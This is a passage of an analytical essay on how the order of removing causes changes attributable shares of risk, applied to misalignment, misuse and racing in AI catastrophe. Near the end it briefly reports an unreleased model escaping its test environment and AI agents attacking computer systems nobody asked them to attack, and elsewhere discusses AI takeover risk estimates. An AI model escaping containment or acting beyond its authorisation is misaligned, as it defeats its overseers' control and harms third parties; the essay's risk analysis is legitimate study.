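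This is a good argument for calculating sequential fractions, but it doesn't show that one order is the right one for dividing up a risk. To choose the next target after smoking, the ministry has to compare several orders. All of them begin with smoking, which has already been removed, so no rule is needed to put it first. And tackling smoking before dust is no reason to attribute to smoking all the coughs that needed both.

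The forecast also assumes that each step removes a cause completely, which few programmes do.

### How choosing the largest drop can fail

Removing the cause that gives the largest drop at each step did best in the factory, but it can prevent far fewer cases than another choice would. Suppose that 60 of 100 cases occur if either A or B is present, 30 come from C, and 10 are background. A planner can remove two of the three causes. Removing only A or only B prevents nothing, because the other still causes the 60 cases, so the planner removes C first and prevents 30. Removing A or B next prevents no more cases, whereas removing both A and B instead of C would have prevented 60.

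Ranking the causes by their single fractions fails in the same way, because those are 30% for C and 0% for both A and B. The shares don't help either. A and B are tied after C is removed, and if the planner removes all three causes, whichever of the two is removed next gets 0% and the other gets 60%.

If C caused only one case instead of 30, the planner would still remove it first and would prevent one case when 60 could have been prevented. *Greed is Still Good* (2018), a paper on this kind of stepwise choice, calls the method "inherently myopic" and notes that its result can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

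Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, explain that stepwise choice is near-optimal when returns diminish, meaning that each step adds no more after other steps than it would have added before them. If removing a cause also never raises the risk, a planner who always removes the cause that lowers the risk most will prevent at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the cases that the best set of the same number of removals would prevent. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) gives this figure and adds that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

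Returns diminish when the causes are synergistic and increase when they are redundant, as A and B are. Dutta and colleagues use a "submodularity ratio" to measure how far returns depart from diminishing. For each group of causes, they divide the sum of what removing each cause separately would prevent by what removing the whole group would prevent. The ratio is the lowest value this can take for any group, whichever causes have already been removed. It is 1 when returns always diminish, and the guarantee weakens as it falls. For A and B it is (0 + 0)/60, or zero, so there is no guarantee.

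Even with synergy, starting with the cause whose removal prevents the most cases can be a mistake. Suppose that, of another 100 cases, 25 need both A and B, 25 need both A and C, 20 need only B, 20 need only C, and 10 are background. Removing A prevents 50 cases and removing either B or C alone prevents 45, so the planner starts with A. The second removal prevents 20 more, for a total of 70, whereas removing B and C would have prevented 90. The planner's result is 78% of the best possible, which is within the guarantee, but 20 more people become ill than if B and C had been removed.

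When the list of causes is short, a planner doesn't have to choose them one at a time. Ten causes make only 45 pairs, so a planner who can remove two can compare every pair. Stepwise choice is useful for problems like placing hundreds of sensors, where there are too many combinations to check.

### Why size is a poor basis for credit

Largest-first rules have a further problem when we use them to divide a risk among its causes rather than to guide action. A tiny change in the data can reverse the order of removal and greatly change each cause's share.

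For the workers exposed to both smoking and asbestos, smoking has the larger single fraction, 85.1% against 78.9%, so it is removed first and asbestos gets 12.2%. Smoking's fraction is larger only because non-smokers with asbestos exposure have fewer lung cancers (67 in 10,000) than smokers without it (95 in 10,000). If the figure for non-smokers were 94 instead of 67, smoking would still be removed first and would get 79.2%. If it were 96, asbestos would be removed first and smoking would get 18.4%. A difference of two cancers in 10,000 workers, which no survey of this kind is precise enough to detect, would therefore change smoking's share by 61 percentage points.

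Removing the largest cause first doesn't always give it the largest share, either. In the town with a 60% chance of a flood and a 50% chance of an earthquake, the flood would be removed first but get the smaller share.

### What a tractability order describes

Ordering the causes by tractability is often closer to what people will do. But that order depends on their plan, which can change even if the causes don't.

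It depends, for a start, on who is planning. An employer can install ventilation but can't easily stop the staff from smoking at home, while a government can tax tobacco. If we use the estimate of 17.0% for dust alone, the employer's order gives dust 17.0% and smoking 34.2%, and the government's gives dust 10.0% and smoking 41.2%. Both divide the same coughs. (An AI developer and a government might likewise disagree about whether misalignment or racing is easier to tackle.)

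When causes are ordered by tractability, their shares also depend on what it costs to remove them and on the date of the calculation. Suppose the government's advisers had put smoking first, and then somebody invented a cheap and comfortable dust mask. Dust would move to first place because it had become easier to remove, and its share of the coughs would rise from 10.0% to 17.0% before anybody had worn a mask.

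Causes that nobody can remove have the opposite problem, because they come last in any tractability order. In the cardiovascular data of Rückinger and colleagues, old age has a share of 13.3% when it is removed last, compared with 54.0% when it is removed first. The 13.3% is a reasonable estimate of how much disease age would still account for if people had none of the other six risk factors, but it does not show that age contributes little to heart disease today.

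Even for planning, low cost alone is a bad guide. Suppose a ministry has a budget of 10. One measure costs 10 and prevents 30 cases, two others cost 5 each and prevent 20 each, and a fourth costs 1 and prevents 1. None of them affects what the others prevent. Starting with the cheapest prevents 21 cases, because after the fourth measure the ministry can afford only one of those costing 5. Starting with the measure that prevents the most cases prevents 30. Starting with the most cases prevented per unit of cost prevents 40, because the ministry can buy both measures costing 5.

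That last rule can also fail if a small, efficient measure uses up money needed for a large one. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* reports that an augmented version of stepwise choice restores the 63% guarantee when returns diminish and every measure has a fixed cost. But measures often share costs. For example, a campaign for exercise might also promote a better diet for little extra money. The paper reports no known guarantee of a fixed percentage when costs overlap like this.

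Feasibility can also enter the calculation through the choice of reference level. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, uses a classification by Murray and Lopez. Their "theoretical minimum" is the exposure distribution with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could achieve it, and the "plausible minimum" is one that people can imagine achieving. The "feasible minimum" is one that some population has already achieved, and the "cost-effective minimum" is what cost-effective measures could bring about. It seems better to account for tractability in the reference level than in the removal order, because a cause that is hard to reduce then gets a modest target that readers can see.

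### When programmes remove only part of a cause

Mason and Tu quote Rowe and colleagues' objection that estimates which eliminate one risk factor completely and leave another unchanged "do not represent realistic scenarios". O'Connell and Ferguson give the example of a higher cigarette tax, which might cut the number of cigarettes people smoke by 5%. The impact fraction measures the effect of a change like this:

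impact fraction = [P(Y) − P(Y with the changed exposures)] / P(Y)

It equals the attributable fraction when the change removes the exposure completely. For a single cause whose prevalence falls from p0 to p1, and under the same assumptions as Levin's formula, it becomes:

impact fraction = (p0 − p1)(RR − 1) / [1 + p0(RR − 1)]

A programme that reaches a fifth of the exposed people prevents a fifth of the cases attributable to the exposure. Ferguson and O'Connell imagine a national walking campaign that reduces inactivity by 20%, and estimate from simulated data that it would prevent 6.7% of strokes. By the same proportion, removing inactivity altogether would prevent about a third of strokes. They warn that 6.7% may be too high in the short term, because people who start walking still have damage from their inactive years.

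A cause's fraction can also fall as the period lengthens. In another of their calculations, 39.7% of the events expected within one year would be prevented without high blood pressure, but only 17.6% of those expected within nine. This pattern is typical of events, such as death, that people can delay but not avoid. A cause with a steady fraction of 25% would rank below high blood pressure in a one-year plan and above it in a nine-year plan. Eide later extended attributable fractions to interventions made at different times, so that planners could distinguish immediate effects from later and cumulative ones.

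Partial removal can also change which cause is worth tackling first. *Prostate Cancer in the MENA Region*, for example, estimates the effect of cutting the prevalence of smoking, inactivity and two dietary exposures by 10 percentage points each among men aged 50 and over. Equal cuts like these prevent more cases when the cause has a higher relative risk. In the earlier example, two exposures each accounted for 30 of 80 cases among 1,000 people, an attributable fraction of 37.5%. One tripled the risk of 300 people, and the other multiplied the risk of 60 people by eleven. Protecting 50 people from the common exposure prevents 5 of the 80 cases (6.3%), while protecting 50 people from the rare one prevents 25 (31.3%).

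The order matters much less when each step is small. For example, a programme might halve smoking and, independently, halve asbestos exposure among the 10,000 workers with both exposures. Halving smoking first leaves 5,000 workers with both exposures and 5,000 with asbestos only. Together they have about 259 cancers instead of 451, so smoking's share is 42.6%. Halving asbestos exposure then leaves 2,500 workers in each of the four exposure groups, with about 156 cancers in total, so asbestos exposure's share is 22.8%. The table gives the shares in both orders for cuts of different sizes.

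| Cut in each exposure | Smoking first | Smoking second | Asbestos first | Asbestos second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.1% | 18.4% | 78.9% | 12.2% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 25.9% | 39.5% | 22.8% | 65.4% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.9% | 7.2% | 15.7% |

If a programme removes a proportion a of one exposure and b of the other, the gap between an exposure's share when removed first and its share when removed second is a × b times the gap for complete removal. Halving both exposures reduces the gap to a quarter, from 66.7 points to 16.7, and cutting both by a tenth reduces it to a hundredth, or 0.7 points. The shares shrink more slowly than the gap, so the order matters little when the planned cuts are modest.

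Ferguson and O'Connell say that attributable fractions tend to overstate what an intervention might achieve. That is true of the totals in the table and of each cause when it is removed first, but a later step can prevent more cancers than its sequential fraction suggests. Removing smoking completely after asbestos prevents 18.4% of the cancers, while halving smoking after halving asbestos exposure prevents 25.9%. The partial programme leaves half the workers exposed to asbestos, and they benefit far more from not smoking than the others do. A ministry that dropped its smoking campaign because 18.4% looked too small would be wrongly assuming that it had removed asbestos completely.

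A programme can also alternate between causes in partial steps, with a small cut in smoking, then one in asbestos, then another in smoking. If the cuts are equal and small enough, each exposure's share falls halfway between its share when removed first and its share when removed second, and which cut comes first makes almost no difference.

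## Misalignment, misuse and racing under all six orders

Comparing misalignment, misuse and racing requires eight risks, which we have to assume because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. The numbers below are hypothetical, not a forecast. They show how much the order of removal can change each cause's share, and we can vary them to see which results still hold.

Suppose that misalignment and misuse can each independently cause a catastrophe within some fixed period, like the flood and the earthquake. While developers are racing, misalignment has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and misuse has a 5% chance. If nobody cut back on safety to compete, the chances would be 8% and 4%. Racing does no harm alone, but it multiplies the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2.5 and from misuse by 1.25.

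With racing, the total risk is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%. Without racing, it is 1 − (0.92 × 0.96), or 11.68%. The other six risks need no arithmetic, because at most one hazard remains in each.

| Causes present | Risk |
|---|---|
| Racing, misalignment and misuse | 24% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 11.68% |
| Racing and misalignment | 20% |
| Racing and misuse | 5% |
| Misalignment only | 8% |
| Misuse only | 4% |
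| Racing only | 0% |
| None | 0% |

Removing each cause by itself gives attributable fractions of 51.3% for racing, 79.2% for misalignment and 16.7% for misuse. They add up to 147.2%, while the joint fraction is 100%.

### Six orders, two answers

If we remove racing first, the risk falls from 24% to 11.68%, a drop of 12.32 percentage points, or 51.3% of the original risk. Removing misalignment next lowers the risk to 4%, so misalignment's share is 32.0%. Misuse accounts for the remaining 16.7%. The shares under the other five orders are calculated the same way.

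| Removal order | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, misalignment, misuse | 51.3% | 32.0% | 16.7% |
| Racing, misuse, misalignment | 51.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| Misalignment, racing, misuse | 4.2% | 79.2% | 16.7% |
| Misalignment, misuse, racing | 0% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Misuse, misalignment, racing | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Misuse, racing, misalignment | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

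Racing's share ranges from zero to just over half, depending almost entirely on whether we remove racing before or after misalignment. Racing gets at least 50% and ranks first if we remove it before misalignment, but gets less than 5% and ranks last if we remove it after. Racing adds 12 percentage points to the hazard from misalignment and only 1 point to the hazard from misuse, so removing misalignment first leaves little for racing to amplify.

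Misuse's share ranges from 15.3% to 20.8%, and both extremes occur when we remove it second. Its share is always 16.7% when we remove it first or last, so checking only those two positions would hide the effect of order, as it did with the gas leak and the arsonist.

This happens because misuse has synergy with racing and redundancy with misalignment. Its share is larger while racing is still present to amplify it, and larger once misalignment can no longer cause the catastrophe. Misuse therefore gets its largest share, 20.8%, when misalignment is removed first and racing last, and its smallest, 15.3%, in the reverse order. Removing misuse first or last meets only one of the two conditions and gives it 16.7% either way. This tie is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, since 5% × 0.80 equals the 4% hazard of misuse without racing.

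### Which order each rule selects

In this model, racing is upstream of both other causes, so removing upstream causes first leaves two possible orders. Racing's share is 51.3% in both, the largest of the three.

Racing comes last if we always remove the cause whose removal lowers the remaining risk most. Misalignment goes first, because removing it lowers the risk by 19 points, compared with 12.3 for racing and 4 for misuse. The remaining risk is 5%, all from misuse. Removing misuse eliminates it, while removing racing would prevent only one point, so misuse goes second and racing's share is zero. If we instead order the causes by their single fractions, racing goes second, but its share is only 4.2%, still the smallest, even though its single fraction is 51.3%.

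The most tractable cause depends on who is acting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. To guard against the use of AI to make known types of chemical and biological weapons, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes filters on what the models will answer, controls on access, and rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards. The company expects to meet its recommended industry-wide standard for this kind of misuse without waiting for anyone else. A company in this position might address misuse first, then misalignment in its own systems, and racing last. That order attributes 16.7% of the risk to misuse, 83.3% to misalignment and 0% to racing.

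One company can do much less about racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories and finds that if one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only partly. One laboratory's decision to slow down therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction in catastrophic risk that a common rule would. A government that can bind every developer might find racing the easiest cause to tackle, and its order of removal would give racing a 51.3% share of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, but warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

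In a third sequence, at least as plausible as these two, companies first add safeguards against misuse, then governments restrain the race, and alignment is solved last. Racing's share is then 50.0%. The company's order also starts with misuse, but racing's share is zero there because alignment research succeeds before treaties do.

None of these programmes would remove a cause completely. A company's safeguards cover only its own models, and a government can leave much undone. As Gan points out, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on how fast developers may go.

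### Does competition make AI less safe?

Racing's rank depends on how much, if at all, it amplifies the other hazards. Some of the most direct evidence that racing affects safety effort comes from the companies' own policies.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that this has not yet happened.

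OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

A company that relaxes an expensive rule has an obvious motive to blame its rivals, so its explanation alone would be weak evidence. But Anthropic's policy also commits the company to delaying development in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match a highly capable model of its own, it would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay to match its competitors if all of them had strong safety measures. So on paper, the company would be more cautious if it faced less competition, which is the kind of dependence the model assumes. We can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic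 would keep these promises, or how many percentage points of risk the extra caution would remove.

Experiments can hold more factors constant than studies of a company's history can. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long they had to catch up.

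The preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice right after their opponent made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though this was significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

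This supports the idea that unsafe development spreads between competitors, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, so it needs replication. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that every pair was in a race. To calculate an attributable fraction, we need to know how many unsafe choices would disappear without racing, and the experiment can't show that because it had no group of people developing alone. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas most of the people harmed by an AI catastrophe would have had no part in the race.

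Expert opinion is consistent with this. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, and their assessments placed competitive dynamics among the five with the most severe expected harms. The definition they used describes an amplifier, since it refers to competition that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution, however, that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the survey of experts, one expert suggests that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company and police one another through it, since none of them wants an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

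Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that companies can compete on safety. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is inducing others to race on both safety and AI development, which is a bad bargain if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, although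 its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

Racing probably makes AI less safe, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it multiplies the risk by 1.2 or by 10.

### How strong the amplification might be

Gan's model gives numbers and treats the danger as one of misalignment. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and develop it until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the probability is 6%. The laboratories devote the same proportion of their computing power to safety in both cases, so racing is more dangerous because it leaves them less time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe.

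Racing's own attributable fraction is therefore (75 − 6)/75, or 92%. Gan also considers a common rule that may delay the end point by no more than 12 months. The best such rule lowers the probability only to 47%, which reduces racing's fraction to 37%. The two fractions differ only because they use different reference levels, so a government that could negotiate one extra year but not four would be wrong to use the 92%.

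Gan calculated these figures by assuming a fast and dangerous race and working out the effect of slowing it; they are not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would devote half of their computing power to research. When Gan instead sets the risk under racing at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which is still an attributable fraction of 85%. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a comparable spread, from a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation to 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort, though those situations differ in more than racing.

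Gan also divides racing into two causes and finds that the order of removal matters there too. One cause is the contest for commercial leadership, and the other is that each laboratory takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. When the race carries a 25% risk, the figures are 69% and 20%. The two causes have synergy because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the chance of winning the contest. The laboratories put 50% of their computing power into research when both causes are present, but would put in 0.33% without the contest and 3.1% if each counted all the danger it created.

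### Changing the assumptions

Four variations test how much the results owe to the numbers chosen at the start:

- **No amplification.** The hazards are 20% and 5% whether or not developers race.
- **Stronger amplification.** The hazards are still 20% and 5% with racing, but only 2% and 1% without it. Racing multiplies misalignment by ten, which is in the region of Gan's results with an unlimited delay.
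- **A direct war risk.** Racing also has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophic war by itself, independently of the other hazards.
- **Much higher hazards.** All four original hazards are four times as high, so they are 80% and 20% with racing and 32% and 16% without it.

The war risk reflects a disagreement about how to classify racing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats geopolitical risk as a catastrophic risk in its own right, and cites a scheme that lists an AI race alongside malicious use and rogue AI systems.

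The table gives the lowest and highest share of each cause over the six orders.

| Model | Total risk | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 0–51.3% | 32.0–83.3% | 15.3–20.8% |
| No amplification | 24% | 0% | 79.2–83.3% | 16.7–20.8% |
| Stronger amplification | 24% | 0–87.6% | 8.3–83.3% | 4.1–20.8% |
| Direct war risk | 26.3% | 11.4–55.6% | 29.2–73.8% | 14.0–18.5% |
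| Much higher hazards | 84% | 0–57.1% | 32.0–95.2% | 4.8–23.8% |

In every model where racing amplifies the hazards, either racing or misalignment has the largest share, depending on which of the two we remove first. This is the most robust result, but it would not hold if racing raised the misalignment hazard by much less than a factor of two. Misalignment would then rank above racing in all six orders. With the other original numbers unchanged, the ranking starts to change once the misalignment hazard without racing rises above 10%.

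Racing's share is zero when we remove it last only if racing is a pure amplifier. If racing also carries a 3% risk of war, its share is at least 11.4%, and the joint fraction for misalignment and misuse falls from 100% to 88.6%. Racing still gets a smaller share than misuse whenever we remove racing after misalignment. The war risk would have to be about 5% for racing to outrank misuse in every order.

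Misalignment has a larger share than misuse in all six of the original orders and in three of the four variations. The exception is the variation with stronger amplification, if we remove misuse first, racing second and misalignment third. Misuse then gets 16.7% and misalignment gets 8.3%, because ending the race has already removed nine tenths of the hazard from misalignment. With the other original numbers unchanged, this reversal happens only if the hazard from misalignment without racing is about 4% or less. So if careful developers could almost eliminate misalignment, it may not rank above misuse in every order.

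The narrow range for misuse is the least dependable result. Its highest share is five times its lowest when amplification is stronger or hazards are much higher. With the higher hazards, removing misuse first lowers the risk only from 84% to 80%, because misalignment would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Removing misuse after misalignment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points.

If all four hazards were a tenth as large, the total risk would be about 2.5%, but racing's share would still range from zero to 51.9%, because smaller hazards reduce only the redundancy between misalignment and misuse.

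### Links that the model leaves out

In all these calculations, the hazard from misuse stays the same when we remove misalignment, although aligned AI may be easier to misuse. Suppose removing misalignment raised that hazard from 5% to 8% while the race continued. Removing misalignment first would then lower the total risk from 24% to 8%, so misalignment's share would be 66.7% instead of 79.2%. If we removed misuse next, its share would be 33.3%, well above its range in the original model.

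How a race ends could also affect misuse. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every discovery immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, because none of them could get ahead. Such publication would presumably also help people who want to cause harm. If it raised the hazard from misuse to 10% while lowering the hazard from misalignment to 8%, the total risk would be 17.2%, and racing's share when removed first would fall from 51.3% to 28.3%.

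Another omission is why people race. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reported in September 2026 that President Trump had warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems. Part of this is ordinary competition for power, but part is fear that a rival would misuse the technology.

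If that fear drives the race, removing misuse would also reduce the hazard from misalignment. Suppose that without misuse, developers raced less hard and this hazard fell from 20% to 14%. Removing misuse first would then lower the total risk from 24% to 14%, and misuse's share would be 41.7% instead of 16.7%. Much of the share attributed to racing in the original model would shift to misuse.

Visible danger can also slow the race down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for greater caution. The first, which concerned misalignment, was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which, by Amodei's account, a group of AI agents attacked computer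 systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The second, which concerned a capability people could misuse, was early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, chief executive Sam Altman then discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

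These events suggest that removing misalignment might also remove a reason to slow down. Gan's model has a related effect: when safety research becomes 25% more productive, the laboratories speed up, and the risk falls from 75% to 66% rather than to the 63% it would reach at their old pace. A partial improvement in alignment may therefore prevent less harm than a calculation that holds racing fixed would suggest. If alignment were complete, a faster race could amplify only misuse. If it raised the misuse hazard from 5% to 6%, for instance, misalignment's share when removed first would fall from 79.2% to 75.0%.

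With these links included, racing affects how dangerous misalignment and misuse are, and fear of both affects how hard developers race, so racing is no longer simply upstream. We then can't apply the rule that put racing first unless we divide the causes by date, as with inactivity and weight. That would require estimating how much of next year's racing will result from this year's fears, which is much harder than measuring people's weight.

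## The removal order implied by published AI risk estimates

Published estimates of AI risk can depend on an unstated removal order. Two people with the same forecasts may disagree about whether most of the danger comes from the race or from misalignment, because one imagines ending the race while AI is still misaligned and the other imagines solving alignment first.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

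In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates Ord's definition of a risk factor: something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A race to develop AI would qualify, though the usual example is a war between great powers.

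In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord measures this factor by imagining a button that guarantees no such war this century. He guesses that pressing it would remove about a tenth of the total risk, or 1.7 percentage points.

This is war's attributable fraction when war is removed first. Ord explains that the measure assumes no other factor has been removed, and that the fractions for different factors "don't have to add to one" because the factors overlap. Removing a second factor may therefore reduce the risk by less than that factor's stated fraction.

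Ord's figures show that climate change's share of the total risk can depend heavily on which other risks remain for it to amplify. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would make some other catastrophe ten times as likely. Ruling it out would then remove 31% of that other risk. For natural pandemics, whose risk Ord puts at one in 10,000, the reduction would be only 0.003 percentage points. Ord thinks it more plausible that the strain of climate change raises the largest risks, such as AI, by about a tenth. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, so ruling out climate change would lower it by 0.9 percentage points, about 300 times as much. If we removed the risk from AI first, this part of climate change's share would disappear.

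The order matters far less for separate hazards with low risks, such as the flood and the earthquake. Elga notes, in a discussion of a paper by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, that Ord also makes this point. If the 10% risk from AI is independent of all the others, AI's share of Ord's one-in-six total risk is 55.6% if AI is removed first and 60% if it is removed last.

War's 10% can't be added to shares like these. Ord expects peace to help because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, so much of the risk that war adds is presumably already included in the estimates for AI and for engineered pandemics (one in 30). This overlap affects Ord's rule, quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, that if all risks are equally tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to what each contributes to the total. For separate hazards, the order of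 removal hardly changes the proportions. If the list also includes factors that amplify those hazards, the rule needs a removal order, or some of the risk will be counted twice.

The wording of the question also matters. *The Precipice* asks how much of the risk would disappear if you *knew* that the great powers would stay at peace. But that knowledge would be evidence that governments were behaving sensibly, which would make other risks look smaller even if war had no effect on them. The button avoids this problem because pressing it changes the world without giving any evidence about it.

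It is still unclear exactly what the button would remove. Countries that never fought but feared a war would keep building weapons, so the button would also have to remove that fear to bring the benefits Ord describes.

The estimate can also change over time. Ord has since written that the danger of nuclear war has grown with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the risk that great-power war adds had doubled and everything else had stayed the same, war's fraction would have risen from 10% to about 18%.

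It is also unclear which risks the AI estimate covers. *The Precipice* attributes the one in ten to "unaligned" AI but also mentions deliberate misuse, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether the figure includes misuse. If it does, perfect alignment would not remove the whole risk. In the interview, Ord gets the figure by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. Preventing either would remove the whole 10%, so whichever we prevent first accounts for all of it, as with the gas leak and the spark.

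### Political will and misalignment

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover belong to five plans that require decreasing amounts of political will:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI develops slowly and under control.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
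- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment.
- In Plan D, a company has little interest in the problem, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort at all.

The risk is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Suppose we start from Plan E and treat Plan A as Plan E with the first cause, a lack of political will, removed. Suppose also that only misaligned AI would take over, so removing misalignment leaves no risk.

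| Removal order | Lack of political will | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Political will, then misalignment | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Misalignment, then political will | 0% | 100% |

Both figures are consistent with Greenblatt's estimates, so a campaigner for a treaty could quote the 90.7% and an alignment researcher could quote the 100%.

The argument for the first row is that political will precedes misalignment in the causal chain, since much of Plan A's benefit comes from ten years of research that makes misalignment rarer.

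The 90.7% can't be attributed to racing alone. The plans differ in how much time there is, who is in charge, how much computing power goes to safety and how fast AI develops. A race affects all of these, but a company with no rivals might still neglect safety, which would also be a lack of will.

To separate even two of these differences, we would need estimates for worlds that none of the plans describes, such as one with ten extra years and nobody working on safety. As an invented example, the risk might be 60% in that world and 40% in one with Plan A's effort but no extra time. Time's share would then be 20% if we added it first and 44% if we added it second, while effort's share would be 46.7% if added first and 70.7% if added second. Each share is larger when added second because, in this example, time is of little use without effort. The actual estimates are compatible with many other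 divisions.

The 75% figure is the risk under Plan E, which may differ from the risk we face now. The present risk would be an average over the five plans, weighted by how likely each is. If that average were 40%, Plan A would remove 82.5% of the risk instead of 90.7%. Greenblatt recommends working mainly to advance Plans C and D, so neither percentage measures what that work would achieve.

### Whether AI is part of every catastrophe

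The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It counts as a catastrophe any five-year period in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start die. The respondents forecast the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow one, it is only a capable assistant. These are the median experts' forecasts:

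| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

If we treat slow progress as the reference level, rapid progress accounts for 80% of the AI-related risk by 2100 in the rapid scenario. This is a removed-first share because the forecasts are not conditional on whether anyone has solved alignment or prevented misuse. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Racing might be dangerous for the same reason, but either racing or rapid progress can occur without the other.

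The experts also forecast the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median forecast was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed 67% of the total to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

Experts who attributed a larger share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a smaller share thought that the main dangers unrelated to AI would exist even without it.

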